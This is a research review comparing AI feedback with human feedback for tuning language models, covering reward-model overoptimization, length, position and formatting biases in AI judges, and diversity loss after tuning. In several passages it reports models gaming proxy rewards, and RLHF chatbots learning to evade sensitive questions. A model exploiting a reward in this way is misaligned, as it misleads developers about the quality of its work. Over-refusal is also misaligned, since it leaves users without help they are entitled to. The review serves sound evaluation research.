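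The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the result is not evidence that reasoning itself does harm. The gold judge also gave only a verdict, so it may have shared the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, about as often as expected by chance.

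Size was a better guide than accuracy for the verdict-only judges. The 14-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter language model better than any smaller judge did. As a rough rule, then, more accurate reward models are better when they differ greatly in size or data, but accuracy fails as a way of choosing between two good ones. A short trial run of the actual training is more informative for that choice.

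### A gold reward that is itself a model

In all these experiments, the true reward is known only because the researchers defined it as some model's judgment. InstructGPT's reward model, used here as the gold model, only approximated its labelers' judgments. For example, the riddle answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model gave this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge".

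Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves capture the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other too closely for the simulation to carry over to the real world. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like an improvement in the simulation.

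Eisenstein and colleagues could observe this effect because they used two graders for the same language models. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2's grades showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the models moved further from their starting point. This suggests that simulations tend to place the peak too late, especially when the gold model and the proxies have a common origin.

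The story-writing experiment shows that a model can earn a high gold rating with work that is far from good. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the highest-rated version of a model began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect this repetition, which a person reading a dozen of the stories would have noticed.

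## Comparisons of AI feedback with human feedback

A model trained with RLAIF has to please people, so the most useful evidence on whether AI feedback is as good as human feedback comes from experiments in which people rated the results. The overoptimization experiments instead defined a model's judgment as the truth.

### How a model produces comparisons

The developer shows a labeling model the prompt and both answers, asks which is better, and reads the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose it gives one answer 0.8 and the other 0.2. The reward model can then learn to predict 80/20 rather than a certain win, which preserves some information about how strongly the labeling model favored one answer.

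The order in which two answers appear can change which one an AI labeler prefers. Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models as labelers. When they swapped the answers, the smallest model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, and the largest did so for 18%. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If an answer gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.

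In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's chatbot to refuse harmful requests without human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles and gave the labeling model one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the model had to judge which response was less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

Bai and colleagues first had a model trained only to be helpful answer harmful prompts, criticize its answers in light of a principle, and rewrite them. When asked for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app, then revised its answer to warn that this would invade the neighbor's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate such revisions and had it write pairs of answers for a labeling model to compare. They then trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons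 about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied much of the feedback.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues concluded that AI feedback on harm equaled or exceeded human feedback. But the two kinds of feedback had different goals. The crowdworkers who supplied the human labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which probably taught the RLHF model to evade sensitive questions. Those who tested the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections, a change Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The RLHF models also started from a plain pretrained model that had not first been trained to imitate revised answers.

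The experiment is better evidence that AI feedback is easy to redirect. Overtrained versions of the chatbot answered many harmful prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human feedback, the same change would have required new labels from people.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

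Lee and colleagues made a much cleaner comparison. They took answer pairs that already had human labels, had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and generating helpful and harmless dialogue, using Anthropic's preference data for the dialogue tasks.

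Three raters assessed the answers to each test prompt. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the answers without ties, which gave these win rates:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

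The adjusted figures estimate the results if both answers were equally long. The adjustment matters for summaries because both methods produced longer ones, at 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for SFT. It removes much of the gain over SFT for both methods. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, on which neither method meaningfully improved on SFT after the adjustment.

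The tie between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries is imprecise, because raters assessed only about 2,000 test prompts across three tasks and several side experiments. If 500 of those prompts went to one comparison, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so RLAIF's true win rate against RLHF could easily be 46% or 54%. Results also varied between experiments, with RLAIF beating SFT 71% of the time in the main test and 67% in a side experiment that used the same labeling prompt.

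These results support the claim that AI labels provided most, and possibly all, of the benefit of human labels. They are weaker evidence that the two are equally good. Also, every model came from one family, and the tasks were fairly easy to judge, since a rater can read a Reddit post and its summary in a minute or two.

On harmless dialogue, raters marked 88% of RLAIF's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. RLAIF's lead over RLHF is statistically significant, but it is only for harmlessness, and people also want a chatbot to be helpful. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless without being helpful.

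The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks (74% against 79% on summaries, 68% against 76% on helpful dialogue and 70% against 72% on harmless dialogue), yet people liked the language models they trained as much or more. A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the language model trained with it, as the overoptimization experiments also showed. The accuracy test may also somewhat favor the reward models trained on human labels, because the held-out labels came from the same source as their training labels.

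Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost \$0.06 and a human one \$0.67 at 2023 prices, so the savings might justify a small loss of quality.

### Feedback or a stronger teacher?

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers needed AI comparisons at all. Developers at the time trained many open models first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4. The models improved in the second step, and developers credited the feedback, but the improvement may have come from switching to GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

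Suppose GPT-3.5's answers average 60 points out of 100 and GPT-4's average 80. A small model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 scores 55. Training it further on GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers raises its score to 65, so AI feedback appears to have added ten points. But if the small model had imitated GPT-4 from the start, it might have scored 70 without any comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts, then used the rest for DPO with GPT-4's preferences. The feedback raised win rates on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, often by more than ten points. But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-step method for every model they tried. When GPT-4 wrote both the SFT answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results.

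They suggest that feedback can only reinforce answers the small model already sometimes produces, whereas imitation can teach it better ones. In their simulation of 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher earned a higher average reward than training the student on comparisons of its own answers, even though every comparison was judged correctly.

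All the judges in these experiments were AI models. The model that supplied the preferences also did the final grading, with the same prompt, which should have favored the feedback recipe. But GPT-4 may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own, which would favor SFT on GPT-4's answers. Human raters would have helped to settle which method the grading favored.

Sharma and colleagues' study undermines many claims about how much AI feedback helps, but it doesn't contradict the finding that RLAIF and RLHF perform about equally well. Lee and colleagues started both methods from the same SFT model, so a weak SFT stage would have affected them equally. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback. People judge answers more easily than they write them, so human comparisons may contain information that human-written answers lack.

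Lee and colleagues also partly answer the claim that the gains come from a stronger teacher. When the smallest PaLM 2 labeled the summaries used to train a model of its own size, people preferred that model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% with the largest labeler. However, the labeler had different training from the model it taught, which might still explain some of the gain.

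Lee and colleagues' result on helpful dialogue is harder to explain away. They skipped the reward model and had the labeler score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The labeler and the starting model were the same saved model, so there was no stronger teacher, yet people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time (before any adjustment for length). Feedback can therefore produce gains that imitation can't. The two papers may differ on the size of those gains partly because Sharma and colleagues used DPO on stored pairs, while Lee and colleagues trained on answers generated during training.

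Self-training can also fail in small models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the original chatbot, which had about 52 billion parameters, and used DPO in the last stage. The procedure reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers by 40.8%, but it also lowered helpfulness scores by 9.8%. The final model showed clear signs of model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from training on its own output. Zhang suggests that a small model's answers may be too poor to learn from. The study had no comparison model trained on human labels, so it limits the claim that models can improve through self-training but doesn't test whether AI feedback works as well as human feedback.

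### Answers that people prefer but that are less often right

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 as the labeler. Human evaluators compared its answers to 240 Chinese prompts with the SFT model's, and also judged whether each answer was satisfactory on its own. They preferred the trained model's answers 58% of the time, but found only 140 of its answers satisfactory, down from 151 before training.

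A drop of 11 answers could be chance, but two other results make a real decline more believable. The number fell to 131 with further training, and the model's average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Li and colleagues found that the trained model's winning answers mostly improved the style of answers that were already satisfactory. One prompt asked for the total cost of a \$25 haircut with a 15% tip. Both models correctly answered \$28.75, but the trained model also showed how to calculate the tip, and its answer won. In other cases, the added detail introduced mistakes. The labels had done little to train the model to answer correctly. Li and colleagues had people check the labels and found that GPT-3.5 had picked the better answer for 78% of open questions, but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice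 questions.

Their remedy was to give the labeler the correct answers to math and multiple-choice questions, so that it could first sort right answers from wrong ones. This raised its accuracy to 80% and 82%. The model trained on the new labels, which also included extra safety data, gave 156 satisfactory answers and beat the SFT model 57% of the time. (The "hybrid" in the method's full name refers to this multi-step labeling by an AI, not to a mixture of human and AI preferences.)

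The experiment shows that a model can become less reliable even as people come to prefer its answers. Models with tied win rates, such as those trained with RLAIF and RLHF, could therefore differ in correctness. The experiment doesn't show that human labels would have worked better, because it included no model trained on them. Human labels might have led to the same problem, since the human evaluators also preferred the more elaborate answers.

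### Combining human and AI labels

Bai and colleagues used human labels for one goal and AI labels for another. Lee and colleagues combined both kinds for a single task and found no measurable benefit. When they trained a reward model on the combined labels, the resulting summaries beat the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

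Later work uses human labels more selectively. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels and uses human labels to correct a targeted 6% of them on Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% on Reddit summaries. A reward model trained on the corrected labels then relabels the whole dataset for DPO. Training on these labels gave a higher win rate than training on human labels alone, probably because human labels contain many mistakes, which the method partly filters out. Adding the same number of human labels at random worked less well than targeting them.

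In the same experiments, training on GPT-4o's labels alone gave a lower win rate than training on human labels, by 6.5 points for dialogue but only 1.0 point for summaries. Only the result for summaries agrees with the earlier tie. The two studies used different labelers and training methods, so it's hard to say why the result for dialogue doesn't.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, route cases in the opposite direction, using a reward model trained on human preferences for most answers and a strong AI judge when the reward model is unsure. They argue that reasoning judges work better on unfamiliar text but take too much compute to use on every answer.

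A third approach is to measure the AI labeler's bias and correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. Suppose people prefer the more formal of two answers 60% of the time, but an AI labeler does so 75% of the time. A million more AI labels would make the 75% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. A few hundred pairs labeled by both people and the AI would reveal the 15-point gap, which the developer could then subtract.

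*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image-generation models. The corrected method clearly outperformed training on uncorrected AI labels, and it matched or exceeded training on human labels alone. So there is decent evidence that a small amount of human feedback can make AI feedback competitive, but this does not show that human feedback is unnecessary.

### Hard and contested judgments

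Average win rates give little information about difficult cases, and some measures of agreement exclude them. Lee and colleagues reported that their best AI labeler agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73–77%. But they tested the AI labeler only on pairs for which the human labeler was highly confident, whereas the figure for people was an estimate for the whole dataset, so the AI labeler had an easier test.

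Predicting one person's taste is harder than predicting what people usually like. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time and beat chance for 79.2% of buyers. The paper concludes that such predictions might be useful for a first check but are too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

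Expert judgment can be even harder for AI models to match. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested in August 2026, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The models' margins of error are about ten points either way, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

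The human figure is also approximate. For many pairs, no other researcher had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal separately, often from two different researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

The models made some of their errors because they put too much weight on how well each proposal answered its research question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so it must have got most of the other 18 wrong. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Many models also changed their preferences when the order of the proposals changed.

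Baig and colleagues limited these 92 pairs to cases where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Without these filters, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. At that level of agreement, human labels aren't a reliable standard for an AI judge to match.

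## Bias tests of AI judges: the preference for longer answers

Length bias in AI judges matters most when they grade preference-tuned models, which usually write longer answers than they did before tuning. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that some judges preferred padded answers. Later tests suggest that newer judges rarely prefer an answer because of filler alone, but that several still favor longer answers when the extra words add detail, sometimes even when the detail is wrong.

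### The padded lists of 2023

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list, for example, became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

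This test is hard to dispute, since nobody has a good reason to prefer the repetitive version. But it covers only one crude way of making an answer longer. Real answers tend to be longer because they include more examples, caveats or steps, which may be worth having. The sample is also small, and GPT-4's two failures in 23 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 28%.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length

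Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models with PPO on three open preference datasets. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that a large part of the reward gains came from a shift toward longer answers. Suppose 100-word answers earn an average reward of 1 and 200-word answers earn 2. A model that writes 100-word answers 80% of the time and 200-word answers the rest of the time averages 1.2. If training reverses those proportions, the average rises to 1.8, even though answers of each length earn the same reward as before.

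When they then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, training reproduced most of the improvement in win rate that ordinary RLHF had achieved over the SFT model. Those win rates came from an AI judge, so the result could mean that RLHF taught the models little besides writing longer answers, or that the judge couldn't tell better answers from longer ones. Either way, AI win rates that aren't corrected for length are weak evidence that RLHF works.

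Human raters also favor longer answers, but less strongly. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, RLHF's lead over SFT on summaries shrank by only about half.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It begins by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

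$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over GPT-4 Turbo. Its answer to prompt $x$ is longer than GPT-4 Turbo's by $\Delta$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these length differences across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly extra length is associated with winning. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a long answer even longer adds almost nothing to the length term. The difficulty of the prompt is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ measures how the model's advantage changes with difficulty.

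The next step sets the length term to zero, recomputes the probability of winning for every prompt and averages the results. Suppose that $\theta$ is −0.3 and $\phi$ is 1, and ignore difficulty. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.46)$, or 61%. Without the length term, the chance falls to $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 43%, so the model is now predicted to lose.

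Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or at length. Its raw win rate was 22.9% for concise answers and 64.3% for long ones. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

These figures show that the padded lists had revealed little about GPT-4's preference for longer answers. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of those lists, yet a later version's score for a single model changed by 41 points depending on what that model was told about length. Some of that difference may have been justified, because the longer answers presumably contained more information.

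The regression cannot separate wins that longer answers deserve from wins caused by the judge's bias. If a model's longer answers win because they include a step that the others omit, the correction attributes the gain to length and removes it. But because the regression estimates $\phi$ separately for each model, the correction should change the results little when length is unrelated to winning. Developers can keep using it with a newer judge that does not favor longer answers.

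### Two tests of the same judges

Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* reports almost no length bias in 21 of them, while *Judging the Judges* tests five of the same models and reports a strong preference for longer answers in two of those five.

The first paper used 2,391 natural pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues had released with human votes. It calculated the correlation between a judge's verdict and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. The second paper used 50 altered pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded short answers averaging 64 words into versions averaging 178. An unbiased judge should have called these pairs ties. Its score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so +1 would mean that the judge always chose the longer answer.

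| Judge | Natural pairs, correlation | Altered pairs, first version of the paper | Altered pairs, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | −0.20 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

The choice of pairs could explain part of the disagreement. In natural pairs, length and quality vary together, so a correlation of zero could hide a bias if the longer answers were worse. Altered pairs come closer to isolating length, but they measure how judges react to filler, which is only one reason answers differ in length.

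The two right-hand columns come from the same experiment, yet three of the five scores changed from negative to positive. The first version of *Judging the Judges* apparently counted verdicts by position, as if answer A were always the longer one, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the attempted expansion had come out shorter than the original. The first version therefore concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. The revised version counts verdicts by which answer was actually longer.

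Recoding 16 pairs out of 50 can change a score by at most 2 × 16/50, or 0.64. The scores of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude all rose by exactly that much, which implies that these judges chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs. For the 34 pairs in which the padding worked as intended, the same arithmetic gives about +0.18 for Llama, +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.21 for GPT-4o and −0.65 for Claude. With so few pairs, only Claude's score is clearly different from zero. (These figures are approximate, because other results in the paper changed slightly between versions, so some of these verdicts probably did too.)

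Most of the strong preference for length therefore comes from 16 pairs in which a model was supposed to lengthen an answer but shortened it instead. The shortened answers may have been defective. If they broke off in the middle, for example, the judges were right to choose the longer ones. The results for real filler suggest that most of these judges were roughly neutral toward it and that Claude disliked it.

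*Judging the Judges* also tested whether judges preferred a complete answer to the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and they did at least 88% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that they respond to quality, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test.

### How a reused length difference could hide a bias

Slots could cause a different error in *Reliability without Validity*, which showed judges every pair in both orders. When the answers trade places, the length difference A − B changes sign. Here is a judge that always picks the longer answer, shown two pairs in both orders:

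| Pair and order | Words in A | Words in B | Verdict | A − B, updated | A − B, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, original | 300 | 100 | A | +200 | +200 |
| Pair 1, swapped | 100 | 300 | B | −200 | +200 |
| Pair 2, original | 150 | 250 | B | −100 | −100 |
| Pair 2, swapped | 250 | 150 | A | +100 | −100 |

For a judge that always prefers the longer answer, the correlation between verdict (+1 for A, −1 for B) and length difference is 0.95 if the software recalculates the difference when the answers are swapped. If the software calculates the difference once per pair and reuses it for the swapped order, the correlation is exactly zero, and the judge appears to have no length bias.

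The paper doesn't say whether its software updated the sign, but the results are suspiciously close to zero. With this many pairs, judges with no length preference should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.02, yet all 21 values are below 0.011. The judges rated the same pairs, so their results aren't independent and luck could explain this. Still, judges that favor better answers should show some correlation with length whenever the better answers in a benchmark tend to be longer or shorter.

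If the software did reuse the difference, only the pairs on which a judge changed its choice with the order would contribute to the correlation. The judges tested for this in the paper did so on 4% to 19% of MT-Bench pairs. Chance would then produce correlations of roughly 0.004 to 0.009, close to those the paper reports. This is circumstantial evidence of an error, and the promised release of the individual verdicts would show whether there was one. Until then, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

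### Longer answers that people did not prefer

Two studies of other media avoid the problem by using human votes as the baseline. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) turned Chatbot Arena conversations into speech and looked at pairs that people had called ties. Where one answer's transcript was at least five tokens longer, every model they tested, including the audio version of GPT-4o, chose the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one. People may have overlooked small differences in quality, but it's hard to see why those would consistently favor the longer answer.

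Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested judges on answers to questions about images. They measured length bias as a judge's accuracy when people had preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when people had preferred the shorter one. For GPT-4o, the gap was 32.9 points. Its length bias was close to zero in both text studies, but judges may behave differently on images than on text.

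Detail mattered even more than length. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one. In one example, the question was what a park in a photograph was called. The correct answer was that the image didn't show the name, but the judge chose an answer that gave one. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

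The gap between informative and uninformative answers was still 44.6 points when both answers were about the same length, so a correction for length would have left most of it. GPT-4o had classified which answers were informative, which may have inflated its own result as a judge, but the other judges also showed large gaps. Having GPT-4o first write its own reference answer reduced its length bias to 16.9 points but slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

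Formatting can also bias AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges almost always preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Two people who compared 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time. One of them was the paper's author, so this is a very rough baseline, but the AI judges' preference was clearly much stronger.

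### Reward models that now penalize length

Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length problem in RLHF to reward models. Developers have since tried to remove it from the training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether those efforts succeeded. They gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect solution to the same school math problem and recorded how often the correct one scored higher. They then repeated the test with a much wordier version of the correct solution.

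| Reward model | Correct solution of ordinary length | Correct solution made wordier |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The solutions in the paper's middle column, labeled "concise", averaged 171 words, about as long as the incorrect ones, which averaged 184. The wordier versions averaged 477. The table therefore covers cases where the correct answer is about as long as the incorrect one or more than twice as long, but none where it is much shorter.

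DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performed at about chance until the correct solution was made longer, and then it chose correctly more often. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer, and AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop in the newer models to overcorrection in the training data. The rewriting may instead have introduced mistakes, since they describe checking the original solutions but not the longer ones.

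A further experiment makes overcorrection more likely. The researchers compared a reward model's internal activations on wordy and ordinary solutions, took the average difference as a "length direction", and removed that component before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, which would be surprising if the solutions were simply wrong. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill had come from length.

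The newer models don't penalize length in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wide range of prompts, all five models gave higher rewards to longer answers, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures combine answers to different prompts, some of which call for long answers. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 across the five models. This figure is more relevant to training, where a reward model ranks answers to a single prompt.

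### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

People often defend AI judges by pointing to their high overall agreement with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench pairs in 2023, and most of the newer judges in *Reliability without Validity* score between 80% and 85%. The paper argues that such figures are misleading because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. It recommends Cohen's kappa:

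$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, which researchers usually call moderate.

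Chance explains only part of that difference. The paper puts chance agreement at about one-third, because the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties may explain the rest, because the 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

In *Judging the Judges*, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreements with people involved ties. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 97 ties and the model called 12. Chance agreement works out at 38%, so the model's kappa of 0.455 corresponds to a raw agreement of 66%, or 136 disagreements. In at least 85 of these, people called a tie and the model picked a winner.

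So a judge with a kappa of 0.48 may still be good at recognizing the better answer when people see a clear difference. Human raters also disagree about ties. In the 2023 data, people agreed with each other on 81% of pairs excluding ties but only 63% including them. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often in both cases.

Kappa also doesn't correct for a length bias. Suppose there are no ties, people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, and a judge always picks it. If the labels are "A" and "B" and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.4. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement is 70% and kappa is zero. The first kappa makes a judge that considers only length look moderately good.

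### Wrong, fixed or dependent on the judge

The 2023 finding was right about GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. They chose the padded answer 21 times out of 23, which is too often to be luck, and the padding added nothing that could justify the choice. It is less clear whether later models share this bias, because none of these studies repeated the padded-list test on newer judges. The closest substitute is the set of 34 pairs in which padding made the answer longer, where none of the five judges showed a clear preference for padding.

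Whether AI judges favor longer answers depends on the judge, on what makes an answer longer, and possibly on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o's score on the altered pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, much as one added sentence had changed GPT-4's verdict on DPO. A judge's results under one prompt are therefore a poor guide to its behavior under another.

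A judge biased toward longer answers can still rank systems well if the systems' answers are similar in length. Rankings of speech systems by GPT-4o's audio version had a correlation above 0.9 with human rankings, because its length bias mainly affected close calls and favored no particular system. Comparisons between a preference-tuned model and the model it was tuned from can't rely on this, because tuning usually changes answer length. They should report both raw and length-controlled win rates, since a lead that appears only in the raw rate may come entirely from longer answers.

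## Measurements before and after tuning: diversity, calibration and lost skills

Win rates can miss side effects of tuning, such as repetitive answers or lost skills, so researchers also measure a model before and after tuning. The difference they find depends heavily on which model they use as the baseline. If it is the pretrained model, the difference includes the effects of SFT, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect diversity differently.

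### Less varied summaries

Kirk and colleagues compared an RLHF model with the SFT model it was trained from, which isolates the effect of RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and measured how much those summaries differed from one another. They also took one summary per post and measured how much those 500 differed, to see whether the model produced one style of summary regardless of the input.

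They counted distinct word sequences, used another model to estimate how much the summaries differed in meaning, and checked how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. By the first two measures, RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied, but reduced variety across different posts far less. Contradictions were about as common in both models' summaries. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model did not reduce variety across posts by the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that smaller loss.

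This evidence comes from summaries, though people usually make the claim that RLHF reduces diversity about chatbots. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in initial tests on instruction-following models, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

They also found that RLHF generalized better than SFT, as judged by GPT-4. RLHF had higher win rates both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. But both models' win rates fell by about the same amount from posts to news, so RLHF was no better at adapting to the new material. It adapted clearly better only on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps.

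A small check with human raters makes the news result less certain. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is far too small to overturn the finding, but it suggests that the gap between the models may be smaller than GPT-4's ratings indicate.

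Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the summarization test with Llama 3.1 8B and more training methods. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries against human-written ones. The last column is the average distance in meaning between 16 summaries of the same text:

| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Diversity |
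|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |

DPO roughly halved diversity, and it improved the win rate on news by 22 points without any news in its training data. PPO and GRPO did about as well on news. This supports both of the 2023 findings. However, adding news to the SFT data, without preference tuning, produced nearly the same improvement on news and more than half of the diversity loss. SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too varied for the task, and that SFT can correct either too much or too little variety.

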